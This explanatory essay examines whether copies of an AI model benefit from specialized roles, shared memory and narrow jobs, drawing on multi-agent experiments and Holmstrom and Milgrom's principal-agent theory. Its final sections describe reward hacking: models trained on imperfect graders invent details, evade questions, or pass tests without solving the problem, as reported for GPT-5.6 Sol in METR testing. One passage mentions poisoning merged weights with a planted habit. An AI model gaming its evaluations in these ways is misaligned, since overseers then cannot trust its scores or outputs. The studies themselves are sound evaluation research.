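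Both versions used the same number of copies and discussion rounds, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the identical experts were a weak baseline. A single copy of the same model scored 48% on a larger set of equally hard problems when told to reason step by step, so five identical experts apparently did worse together than one copy could do alone. Second, the specialists had better instructions. Each had a sentence describing what to look for, while the experts were told only that they were experts. A better test would have given all five descriptions to every copy, or to one copy that worked through them in turn with the same compute.

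Gu and colleagues' full system, which also splits a problem into smaller tasks, did better than one copy on hard mathematics and worse on several easier tests. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, Qwen scored 89.3% when it answered directly and 79.0% as a team. Gu and colleagues think that discussing an obvious answer can make agents doubt it. They also acknowledge that teams often fail to beat single agents despite using more compute, citing a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, among others.

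Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, used a market to determine which roles survived, rather than assigning them permanently. Their agents all run on the same model but have different instructions and, in some tests, different tools. At each step, agents that judge they have something to contribute bid for the right to act, and the highest bidder wins. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent collects the reward for a correct result. Suppose one agent bids 2 to search a company's filings. A second then bids 5 to analyze what the first found, and earns a reward of 8. The first pays 2 and receives 5, the second pays 5 and receives 8, and each makes a profit of 3. Agents that lose money go bankrupt, while rich ones produce new agents with slightly altered instructions.

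In a test on financial research, each specialist had only one of four tools. After 30 training tasks, the group scored 60%, while a single agent with all four tools scored 45%. Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with every tool to the market to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly, but soon only one generalist remained, while the specialists in company filings and in web search grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's instructions had become a long list of general precautions, whereas the specialists' instructions precisely addressed a few mistakes, such as using figures from the wrong fiscal year.

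All the agents had the same weights, so the result is evidence for narrow instructions and tools, but not for or against narrow models. It is also evidence about which agents survive in this particular market, and those may not be the agents that give the most correct answers for the compute they use. For example, new agents automatically bid slightly more than their competitors the first time they can act, and their bids never change after that.

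The comparison with single agents wasn't fair in the sense described above. Qi and colleagues don't report a result for a single agent given the same compute, and the group improved its instructions during training while the single agent that scored 45% didn't. Another system, whose agents had all the tools and could also learn from experience, scored 50%. The test had only 20 questions, so scores of 60% and 50% mean 12 and 10 correct answers. On the MATH test, the headline score of 57.0% with Llama 3.1 was the best of several runs. The average was 43.9%, below the 51.9% of a single unrestricted agent.

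One of Qi and colleagues' case studies suggests that roles can become unnecessary as instructions improve. On a physics question early in training, the group took ten steps and used all five roles, with the verifier checking the executor's work three times. The executor's instructions gradually came to include similar checks, such as putting the answer back into the original equations. On a later question about purifying proteins, the group needed only three steps and got full marks. Verifiers were still available but judged they had nothing to add. These were different questions, and another late one again took ten steps, so the evidence is only suggestive.

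### Job titles and procedures

A role usually combines a title, such as "data scientist", with instructions on how to do the work. Orogat and colleagues tested the two separately. They asked GPT-4o mini to write programs that make predictions from data, gave it one of four professional titles or none, and scored the programs' predictions. Each agent worked alone, so the results concern how a role affects a single copy.

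The titles made almost no difference. On a set of Yelp reviews the model scored 41.9 out of 100 without a title and 41.9 with each of the four. Asking it to write its own plan first didn't help either. When the researchers supplied a procedure written from expert practice, the score rose to 96 without a title and 100 with any of them. On another dataset, Volkert, it rose from about 65 to 95. The procedure hardly helped on two of the five datasets, and each version ran only once. (A perfect score on real reviews is also unusual enough to make one suspect that the procedure suited that dataset especially well.)

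Access to more information, through a tool that summarized the data, raised the score on one dataset from 37 to as much as 79 but lowered it on another from 35 to as little as 19. So the information and guidance that come with a role seem to matter far more than its name. This may also explain Gu and colleagues' result, since their specialists had some guidance on what to do, while their identical experts had only a title.

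If the benefit comes from procedures, the hospital may not need a different copy for each one. One copy can load each procedure when it needs it, as it can load the skills for insurers' billing rules.

Stronger models may also gain less from having the job divided for them. In another experiment, Orogat and colleagues made ten models write a plan before answering. A plan in ordinary prose raised the school mathematics score of Qwen-7B, a weak model, from 13.0% to 28.7%. But planning never raised the scores of the three newest models (two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5) by more than 0.2 points on any test. The planning feature built into CrewAI, a popular program for running agent teams, made these models take 2.5 to 15 times as long. They already scored close to 90% or more without a plan, so planning might still help them on harder work such as large software projects.

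### Do copies fail on the same problems?

A second worker is most useful when it succeeds where the first one fails. Gu and colleagues' programming tests give some idea of how often this happens with copies. They had a model write ten programs for each problem and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would work. If $c$ of the $n = 10$ programs pass the tests, that chance is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

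For instance, if three of the ten programs work, a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and at least one of five attempts succeeds about 92% of the time. If none of the ten works, extra attempts don't help.

On the HumanEval programming test, Qwen2.5-72B solved 67.1% of the problems with one attempt and 81.6% with five. If each attempt had an independent 67.1% chance of success on every problem, five attempts would have solved 99.6%. So the failures were heavily concentrated on the same problems. Part of the reason is surely that some problems are harder for anyone, so another model might have failed on many of them too.

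Shared mistakes can make a vote among copies worse than a single answer. Suppose each copy has a 40% chance of being right about a scan, and the copies that are wrong all make the same mistake. A majority vote among five copies is then right only 32% of the time, because the copies that are right are usually outnumbered. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, a vote among five answers from GPT-4o mini raised the score on school mathematics from 87.1 to 92.6 but lowered it on competition mathematics from 50.9 to 37.7. Shared mistakes may partly explain the drop.

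Copies that can read one another's work are even less independent. When Yang and colleagues withheld feedback from the team without roles, Gemma 4 gave the same answer throughout in 84.5% of the cases it got wrong, but gpt-oss did so in only 20.8%.

Using different models might avoid this problem, and Imas and colleagues' theory also predicts a gain from mixing workers with different strengths. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* includes a small test in which AFlow designed workflows for GPT-4o mini alone, for Claude 3.5 Haiku alone, and for both together.

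| Test | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1 | 90.8 | 87.0 |
| MBPP | 78.8 | 83.6 | 80.0 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 91.2 | 93.6 |
| MATH | 55.6 | 50.5 | 55.7 |
| HotpotQA | 72.1 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| DROP | 83.1 | 86.8 | 85.5 |

The mixed team never beat the better of the two models by more than half a point, and on three tests it did worse. Its average score was 79.5. Using GPT-4o mini for the two mathematics tests and Haiku for everything else would have averaged 80.8, although nobody could be sure of that choice before seeing the results. So in this study, choosing the right model for each kind of task worked better than having both work on every task. The researchers call it a pilot study and point out that the mixed workflows weren't well optimized. Different models also can't reuse each other's stored results, as copies of the same model can.

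This test doesn't show whether different models share fewer mistakes than copies do. Two models can have the same average score whether they fail on the same problems or different ones. To find out, the hospital would have to give both models the same scans and count how often both were wrong about the same patient. If each is wrong for 10% of patients and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong for 1% of patients. If they make the same mistakes, both will be wrong for 10%, and the second model won't catch any of the first one's mistakes.

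### Work that gains from more copies

Several copies can usefully search for a solution in parallel if there is a reliable way to recognize a good result. In Gu and colleagues' programming tests, five direct attempts by Qwen produced at least one working program 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.5% for a single attempt by their AI team. The five attempts didn't need roles because random variation was enough to make the programs differ. The gain depends on tests that can identify the working program, so a hospital with five different readings of a scan can't use them in the same way if it can't tell which is right.

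Using a separate copy as a checker helps if that copy has something the first one lacked, such as a biopsy result or a context without the first copy's reasoning. According to Yang and colleagues, Huang and others found that models became less accurate when they corrected themselves using only their own judgment, and more accurate when the correct answer was used to decide when they should stop. In another study that Yang and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model the same false claim under different role labels. Changing only the label shifted the model's correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points, so it may help not to tell the checker who wrote the report. A reviewer with the same weights, the same context and no new information is probably the least useful kind.

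A team of copies can also do better than one copy when the work divides into nearly independent parts, especially when there is a lot of it. Gu and colleagues tested Qwen on questions about nested, structured text. On the simplest texts, one copy reasoning step by step scored 86.7% and the team scored 83.5%. On the most complex, the single copy scored 42.3% and the team 52.1%. The five helpers with the scanner files also had work that could be divided this way, but the answer depended on connecting two of the files.

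When copies have to agree, each one can use more tokens as the group grows. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* describes research by Kim and colleagues (2025) that relates a team's performance to its size, its coordination structure, the model's ability and the task. Orogat and colleagues varied team size and coordination structure in an exercise where each agent must choose a color different from its neighbors'. In one type of network, 4 agents used about 125,000 tokens and 100 agents used 10.4 million, so each agent used more than three times as many tokens in the larger group. More connections didn't always help. When 50 agents had to pair up, they succeeded 24% of the time if everyone could message everyone else, and 80% if messages passed through a hierarchy. These groups had to exchange messages because each agent knew only part of the situation. A single copy that could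 see the whole network wouldn't have needed to send any.

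## What happens when copies learn different things on the job?

So far, the copies have started each job with the same skills and usually lost what they learned when the job ended. Employees keep what they learn, and some of it is useful in only one place. After a year, a billing clerk at the hospital knows that one insurer rejects any bill it receives on a Friday afternoon and that Dr. Novak writes his ones like sevens, which no training course would have taught her.

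Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, called this "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". He thought that almost everyone has some of it that others lack, and that society benefits from it only if the person who has it makes, or helps make, the decisions that depend on it. He argued that central planning fails to do this because a central board can't collect all this knowledge. Circumstances change quickly, and the board's statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality. Copies would weaken part of his argument, since they could send a central copy full records of what they had seen. But the central copy would still have to read the records and find what matters.

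Economists call a skill firm-specific if it is worth more at one employer than elsewhere. The clerk can use her bookkeeping skills at another hospital, but not her knowledge of Dr. Novak's handwriting. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who imagined a company of copied engineers, argues that most jobs depend heavily on such knowledge. He gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that nobody will find it worthwhile to build one training process for the way a particular lab prepares its slides, and then another for the lab's next small task.

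Experience can also make identical people different, as it did Smith's philosopher and porter. *A Microeconomic Mechanism for Economic Growth* (Yang and Borland, 1991) explains economic growth by a division of labor that develops over time. In Ricardo's theory people differ before they trade, but here they come to differ through learning by doing. Suppose two clerks can each read 4 scans or prepare 8 bills an hour. After a year on scans, one reads 6 an hour, and after a year on bills, the other prepares 12. In an eight-hour day they now produce 48 scans and 96 bills. If they exchanged jobs, they would produce 32 scans and 64 bills, a third less of each. *Specialization, Product Development, Evolution of the Institution of the Firm* (Borland and Yang, 1995) adds that the outcome depends on how efficiently people can trade.

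### One model, two clients

Two copies of one model might do accounts for a year, one for a hospital and the other for a shipping company. Whether they are still interchangeable at the end depends on how the operator stores what they learn.

If the operator clears the copies' contexts every evening and saves nothing, the copies stay interchangeable, but the hospital's copy starts each day without what it learned about Friday afternoons. If someone at the hospital spends 20 minutes each morning explaining such things, that takes about 83 hours over 250 working days.

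If each copy keeps written notes instead, the two soon behave differently, but only because they read different notes. The operator can give the hospital's notes to the shipping company's copy, which can then take over the hospital's accounts. At the reading speed assumed earlier, 5,000 tokens a second, it would read 50,000 tokens of notes in ten seconds. The copies are interchangeable as long as the notes are handed over with the job and contain everything that matters.

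Patel doubts that notes can contain everything that matters. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. No student would play well on a first attempt, however good the instructions became. He had noticed something similar when writing with AI. A model's suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and improved after he rewrote some of them, but they were bad again in the next session. Even Claude Code, a programming agent that summarizes its own work as it goes, often undid an improvement they had made together because its summary left out the reason for it.

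The operator's remaining option is to train each copy further on its own year of work. The two copies then have different weights and are no longer interchangeable between clients. The hospital's copy may have learned things about the hospital's accounts that it couldn't write down, so the shipping company's copy couldn't fully replace it, even with a file of notes.

Separate weights also cost more to run. Chips work efficiently when they process many requests against the same weights at once. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to make full use of its chips, and that one person running a private version alone might use compute 100 times less efficiently. A large hospital group could keep its own version busy, but a village clinic couldn't. (The penalty is smaller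 if the clinic's knowledge fits in a small add-on to shared weights.)

### When is experience worth sharing?

The operator could instead collect what every copy has learned and give all of it to every copy. The copies would then be interchangeable again, each with the experience of all of them. They stay specialized if keeping or merging all that experience takes more resources than sharing it is worth.

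Suppose a hospital group has $n$ clinics with one billing copy each. Let $b$ be the yearly value of one copy's experience to one other clinic, and $M$ the yearly cost of sharing everything, including the cost of checking the lessons and of mistakes when a copy applies one in the wrong place. Each of the $n$ copies has something to offer the $n-1$ others, so sharing everything is worthwhile when

$$n(n-1)\,b > M.$$

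With 50 clinics, $b$ at \$200 and $M$ at \$300,000, the benefit of sharing is $50 \times 49 \times 200 = \$490{,}000$. This is more than $M$, so the group should merge. If most of what each copy learns applies only to its own clinic and $b$ is \$100, the benefit falls to \$245,000, which is less than $M$, and the group should keep the copies' experience separate.

The group can also share only some lessons. Suppose $b$ is \$100, but the lessons about national insurers, a tenth of the total, provide 80% of the benefit and cost \$60,000 to share. Sharing only these brings in \$196,000, for a net gain of \$136,000. Each copy then knows both the national insurers' rules and the habits of its own clinic's doctors.

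The formula treats $b$ as fixed, but $b$ probably falls as $n$ grows, because copies in similar jobs learn many of the same things. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a lot on the job and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. A reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that in AI research or physical work even the billionth copy might see something important and new. Both may be right, but about different jobs. Sharing the answer to a billing problem gains little if every copy meets that problem in its first week, and nothing if the answer holds in only one clinic. The lessons most worth merging, such as how to recognize an unusual kind of insurance fraud, are useful in many places but rarely come up.

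In his essay on automated firms, Dwarkesh assumes that merging will be easy and almost perfect. A central AI executive would constantly send out specialized copies and reabsorb what they had learned, without losing any of their tacit knowledge. If so, $M$ would be tiny and copies would specialize only between mergers. In a later essay, he relays a more modest version from the researcher Beren Millidge, in which quite specialized agents do the work and a central model periodically learns from all of them.

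### What systems can do so far

The main technical obstacle to learning in the weights is catastrophic forgetting, where training on new material damages what a model already knew. *Your LLM Has Amnesia* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model on a stream of trivia facts and then tested it on a different set of questions. Ordinary training, which can change every weight, lowered its performance on those questions by 89%. When the researchers changed only the most relevant part of special memory layers, performance fell by 11%. An operator who updated a model every night would still worry about a loss of that size.

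Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology had better results with a method called Synapse, according to the business news site Inc. Russia. They invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 football World Cup, so that no model could already know the answers. Synapse uses a second model to turn the new facts into practice articles and questions, then trains the first model on them. After this training, Gemma 3 answered 79.1% of questions correctly, compared with 53.7% for one of the best alternative methods, and Llama 3.1 answered 73.7%, compared with 63.3%. But the updated models were sometimes worse at recalling exact figures, such as the wind speed in an invented hurricane, and looking the figure up in a database still worked better. The researchers haven't tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

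The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights studied its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, then edited its own weights directly, without any training. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that improvements accumulate, as they would need to over a year on the job. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and nobody had independently replicated the result when the article appeared.

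Written memory avoids forgetting, but a copy has to find the right note when it needs it and ignore the others. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online post, accepts that updating weights at work usually leads to forgetting or to very small gains, but argues that longer contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could provide much of the same benefit without a breakthrough. In the post's example, Claude ignores an irrelevant note about an apple, while Kimi K2.5 always finds a way to bring it up. If a merged memory holds notes on one insurer that wants the scan listed before the consultation and another that wants the reverse, a copy that retrieves the wrong note will send a bill that the insurer rejects.

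Copies may also lose information when they pass on what they know. *Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) measured how many facts very small models could receive and report correctly at once. A model with 1.5 billion weights was right less than half the time once it had about three facts, while one with 3 billion was still right more than half the time with ten. Even the larger model did worse when it had to accumulate facts over several rounds of messages, because the messages grew long and its running answer drifted. Today's leading models would surely do better, but these results are a reason to doubt that copies can merge what they know through conversation without losing some of it.

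Companies are selling or developing versions of this anyway. According to Inc. Russia, the startup Trajectory lets clients connect an open model to their work software and keep retraining it on feedback. Its customers include Harvey, which uses it to teach models the finer points of analyzing contracts. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes Engram, whose founders want to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that it knows the company as well as an employee of several years does. None of this is independent evidence that a model improves over a year the way a good employee does.

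### Who is allowed to learn from whom

Some experience should stay separate even if merging becomes perfect. The hospital's copy has seen patients' records, and the hospital can't let the shipping company's copy learn from them. If copies of one model advise two companies that are suing each other, neither company will agree to share what its copy has learned. Written memories are fairly easy to keep separate, because the operator can store each client's file apart and delete it when the contract ends. It's much harder to remove one client's secrets from weights that were also trained on a thousand other clients' work.

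One advantage of a copy over a person is that an operator can keep what it learned at one hospital from a rival, by starting the rival's copy without the first hospital's notes. A clerk who moves to the rival takes her knowledge with her, whatever her contract says.

Ownership of the lessons is harder to settle because the AI provider and the customer both have good reasons to want them. Patel points out in his *8 Predictions* that a customer can now start a programming project with one company's AI and finish it with another's. If the AI learned from the customer's work, leaving would be like firing an employee with months of experience, so the provider could charge more. He expects providers to offer discounts to customers who let their models train on the work, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse. But a firm staffed by copies can't stay ahead by having better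 workers, since its rivals can run copies too. Patel thinks its advantage would come from industry-specific knowledge and data, which gives it a strong reason not to share them.

Pooling also spreads bad lessons. Patel worries that a user could plant a malicious habit that ends up in the main model. If copies learn separately, the habit harms one client, but after a merger it could harm them all.

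These barriers divide experience by client rather than by profession. A hospital can let one copy learn from both its scans and its bills, while two radiology copies at rival hospitals may never share what they learn.

### How soon will models learn like employees?

In June 2025 Patel put the odds at about even that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does on the job. He thought that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because AI could not yet learn this way. Once it could, he expected rapid change, because copies could pool what they learned and one AI would in effect be learning every job at once.

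The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that further training could work much like human learning, in which people notice that something went well or badly and adjust. In his view, current models do this less well because they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. He also thought that in many jobs, including software engineering, something other than a lack of learning on the job was holding AI back. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* makes the more practical point that once someone has worked out how to get an AI to do a task, no one has to work it out again.

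People inside AI companies disagree too. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, sided with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem may be easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In the middle of that year, Patel was still writing about continual learning as something yet to come. The experiments above support him so far, though they used fairly small models, and the leading companies may have unpublished results.

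Another reader of Patel's argued that having many copies could make up for slow learning. If an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn something, 10,000 copies can together learn in one year what a person learns in ten. The reader made an exception for skills like winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

Hayek's kind of knowledge seems to belong with that exception. There is only one Dr. Novak, and at that rate of learning, a copy that worked on his bills for 2,000 hours a year would learn in that year what a person learns in two hours. Notes suit such facts better, because a copy can use a fact after reading it once. A sensible operator would therefore train widely useful skills into the weights and keep local facts in files.

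### Could memory alone create roles?

Ferreira proposes that copies might settle into different roles just because they remember different things. His "cognitive cell" is a small model with fixed weights, a limited memory and a way of sending messages. All cells in a group start out identical. If one happens to handle the first billing dispute, its notes make it slightly better at the next one, so it may get that one too. This is learning by doing, with the lessons stored in notes. It resembles the way small differences between clonal ants grow into lasting ones.

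Ferreira hypothesizes that stable roles appear once the group is large enough and its tasks demanding enough, and that a group with such roles outperforms any group of the same size without them. He hasn't tested this. His experiments measured voting, communication and how well cells pass on facts. One direct test would be to swap two cells' memories and see whether their roles switch too.

His measurements do suggest one benefit of letting memories diverge. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the copies' errors, a vote among $N$ copies is worth roughly as much as a vote among

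$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. On arithmetic problems $\rho$ was 0.58 for the smaller model and 0.92 for the larger, so 100 copies were worth only about 1.7 and 1.1 independent voters. Ferreira expects different memories to lower $\rho$, although he has only tested the effect of making the answers more random. If they lowered it to 0.2, 100 copies would be worth nearly five voters. Merging everyone's experience would give that up.

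### Copying the experienced copy

When a person becomes the only one who understands a hospital's accounts, she is hard to replace and can ask for more money. An AI copy that spends a year on the same accounts also learns things the other copies don't know, but its operator can duplicate its notes or updated weights. If the hospital opens a second billing office, it can start another copy there with that year of experience on the first morning. Dwarkesh extends this idea to whole teams, suggesting that a firm could copy a group that already works well together and give each new group a different project.

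Specialization that comes from experience therefore needn't make the specialist scarce. Copying can't supply experience that nobody has gathered yet, since the first year still takes time and two copies of the same experienced clerk know no more than one. Once the experience exists, only compute and the owner of the memory limit the number of experienced copies. If the provider owns the memory and won't let the hospital move it, the hospital may pay as much for its experienced copy as it would have paid to keep an irreplaceable clerk.

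## Are jobs kept narrow so that performance can be measured?

An experienced clerk, or an AI copy with a year of notes, could often do more than one job. An employer may still keep the job narrow because performance in a narrow job is easier to judge. The employer can check a clerk's bills for errors in a few minutes, but it is much harder to judge a month's work by someone who prepares bills, calms worried patients and trains new staff.

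Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, wants work done, and an agent does it. The principal can't observe everything the agent does, so she pays for something she can observe. The agent then has a reason to work on what she pays for, even where it differs from what she wants.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyzed the case of an agent who has several tasks, some of which the principal can measure better than others. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but miss much of what a good teacher does to encourage curiosity and creative thinking.

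### A teacher paid by test scores

Suppose the teacher spends $t_1$ hours a week on basic skills and $t_2$ hours on creative thinking. Her pupils' test result is $t_1 + e$, where $e$ is noise, meaning everything else that moves the scores, such as an outbreak of flu. The school pays her a salary $w_0$ plus $p$ for each point of the result. Teaching tires her, and $C(t_1,t_2)$ is what that costs her in money terms. She also dislikes uncertain pay. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and $r$ measures her aversion to risk, the uncertainty is as bad for her as losing $\tfrac{1}{2}rp^2\sigma^2$. She therefore chooses her hours to maximize

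$$w_0 + p\,t_1 - C(t_1,t_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,p^2\sigma^2.$$

Her hours don't affect the risk term. She adds hours of basic skills until one more would cost her $p$, and hours of creative thinking until one more would cost her anything at all, because the school pays nothing extra for them. (Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some work, so she does teach some creative thinking for her salary.)

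If the school raises $p$, she teaches more basic skills. That tires her, so for each extra hour she cuts creative thinking by $k$ hours. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be what an hour of each is worth to the school, and $c$ the rise in $p$ that it takes to get one more hour of basic skills. That hour adds $v_1 - kv_2$ in value. It costs the teacher $p$ in tiredness and $rp\sigma^2c$ in extra risk, for which the school has to compensate her. The best bonus makes the gain equal to the cost:

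$$p = \frac{v_1 - k\,v_2}{1 + r\,\sigma^2 c}.$$

Noise and risk aversion make the bonus smaller, but the numerator matters more here. If $v_1$ is \$30, $v_2$ is \$20 and $k$ is one half, the best bonus for a test that measures basic skills without noise is \$20. If an hour of creative thinking were worth \$60 instead of \$20, the best bonus would be zero, even with no noise in the test.

In the extreme case, a teacher's fatigue depends only on her total hours, not on how she divides them between tasks. Any bonus for measured results, however small, then makes her stop teaching creative thinking completely. If that part of the job is essential, the school should pay a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home-repair contractor whose customer can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. The result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

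### Why two identical workers might get different jobs

If the school can separate the two kinds of teaching, it could also have one teacher cover basic skills and earn a large bonus, while another teaches creative thinking for a salary. The bonus can't draw effort away from creative thinking because the teacher who earns it doesn't teach it.

The same logic applies when every task can be measured but some measures are noisier than others. A worker who finds all hours equally tiring drops any task that pays less per hour than the rest, so all her tasks must have the same bonus rate. The employer should therefore avoid giving noisily measured tasks to a worker with a high bonus rate.

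For example, suppose there are five tasks of one hour each. Three have a noise variance of 1 and two have a variance of 9. One worker does three tasks and the other does two. If effort costs half the square of the hours worked, the employer has to pay rates of 3 and 2. With $r = 2$, the risk cost of a task is the square of the rate times the variance. Giving the three easily measured tasks to the first worker costs

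$$9 \times (1+1+1) + 4 \times (9+9) = 99.$$

If the workers exchange one easy task for one hard one, the cost is

$$9 \times (1+1+9) + 4 \times (1+9) = 139.$$

Holmstrom and Milgrom show, as a general result in their model, that one worker should get the tasks that are easy to measure, with stronger incentives and more work, and the other should get the rest. The workers in the model are identical, so this reason to specialize doesn't depend on differences in skill and might also apply to copies of an AI.

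They acknowledge that the result assumes the employer can group tasks in any way she likes, which they say "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed". For example, a factory can't make one worker responsible for speed and another for care if both are needed to make the same part.

### Evidence from firms and schools

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on electronics companies. The best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives was how difficult the company found it to measure each person's sales. Owners of fast-food franchises keep at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. These patterns fit the theory's predictions about pay, but they don't show that firms keep jobs narrow to make performance measurable.

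Randomized trials in schools test the effect of a bonus more directly. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a two-year trial in 100 Kenyan primary schools. In a randomly chosen half, teachers could win prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary if pupils did well in district exams. A pupil who missed an exam was counted as scoring very low. Results on the prize formula rose substantially, but about two-thirds of the rise came from more pupils sitting the exams. Pupils scored higher on the exams that counted towards prizes but showed no clear gain on exams that didn't. Teachers who could win prizes held more test-preparation sessions, but they set no more homework than teachers in the other schools and were absent just as often, about one day in five.

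This supports only part of the theory. Teachers put more effort into what the prizes rewarded, but attendance and homework didn't fall, so there is little sign that they took this effort from the rest of their work.

Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, found clearer harm from paying teachers for test scores. In an 18-month trial in 234 private schools in Pakistan, some teachers got a flat 5% raise. Others got a raise of 0 to 10%, based either on their pupils' test scores or on their manager's rating. Both kinds of performance pay raised scores by 0.09 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. But pay for test scores also made pupils enjoy learning less and more likely to want to change schools. Their teachers spent five times as much class time on test preparation and yelled more. Pay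 based on managers' ratings did none of this harm and slightly improved pupils' social and emotional development.

Neither trial split teaching into a tested job and an untested one, so neither shows whether narrow jobs work better. The Pakistani trial shows an alternative, which is to keep the job broad and have someone judge all of it. How well that works depends on the judge, and Andrabi and Brown couldn't rule out that ratings by the worst fifth of managers had no effect.

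### What changes when the worker is a model

Much of this doesn't apply to AI. A copy needs no wage, doesn't get tired and isn't hurt by an unlucky score. It has no career of its own, so promotion can't motivate it. Copies also don't apply for jobs, so performance pay can't change who applies. In the Pakistani trial, performance pay attracted better teachers, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL.

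But Holmstrom and Milgrom say their argument doesn't depend on risk aversion. An agent can put effort into the wrong parts of the work whenever the principal can't observe its full value, whether the work is a scan report or a school lesson.

For an AI model, training takes the place of pay. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works even if the model has no desire for a high score, because training strengthens whatever produced one. Compute takes the place of working hours. A copy with a limit of 2,000 tokens can use them to check its facts or to make the report look thorough.

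Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put this into a formula. Let $w$ be how much the developer values some quality of the work, $m$ the weight the grader gives it, and $\lambda$ a number between 0 and 1 for how far the model's behavior follows the score rather than the developer's real aims. The model then behaves as if the quality had the weight

$$\lambda m + (1-\lambda)w \ \text{ if the grader scores it,} \qquad (1-\lambda)w \ \text{ if not.}$$

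Suppose clarity and accuracy in a report are each worth 1 to the hospital, and the grader scores only clarity, with a weight of 1. If $\lambda$ is one half, the weights are 1 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy. If each quality rises with the square root of the effort spent on it, the model puts 80% of its effort into clarity, when an even split would be best for the hospital. At $\lambda = 0.9$, it puts 99% into clarity.

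Wang and Huang conclude that such distortion is inevitable under any evaluation that leaves something out. The size of the distortion varies, though, because improving one quality can also improve another. Economists call two tasks complements if effort on one makes additional effort on the other easier, and substitutes if it makes it harder. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares these relationships to the way the qualities of an AI system's output depend on one another. If careful reasoning makes a report both clearer and more accurate, scoring clarity improves accuracy too. Wang and Huang accept that this reduces the distortion, but they expect some to remain.

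### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a model's improvement it can account for. They trained small models, with 1 to 2 billion weights, to get high scores from a grader that was itself a model trained to predict which of two answers is better. Two larger graders stood in for true quality. The share of the gain in score that true quality didn't match is

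$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in quality}}{\text{gain in score}},$$

so if the score rises by 2 units and quality by 1, half of the gain is empty. In their experiments the share was between 41% and 66%. Quality mostly stopped improving and didn't collapse.

Models learned different bad habits from two graders, neither of which could check facts. One grader gave higher scores to confident, specific answers. When asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, models trained with it invented details 97% to 100% of the time. The other grader gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent. Models trained with it invented details much less often (17% and 30% of the time), but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. The models' tendency to agree with a user's wrong suggestion barely changed in training, because neither grader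 gave higher scores for agreement.

For some tasks, a developer can replace the learned grader with a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. Results used this way in training are called verifiable rewards. Wang and colleagues found that in three public series of models with 7 or 8 billion weights, headings, lists and similar formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during training on preferences between answers, but no more common in the final stage, which used verifiable rewards.

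A checking program still misses any quality it wasn't written to check. Code can pass every test and be impossible for anyone else to maintain. A model may also find a way to pass without solving the problem, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did when it was tested by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems (METR 2026).

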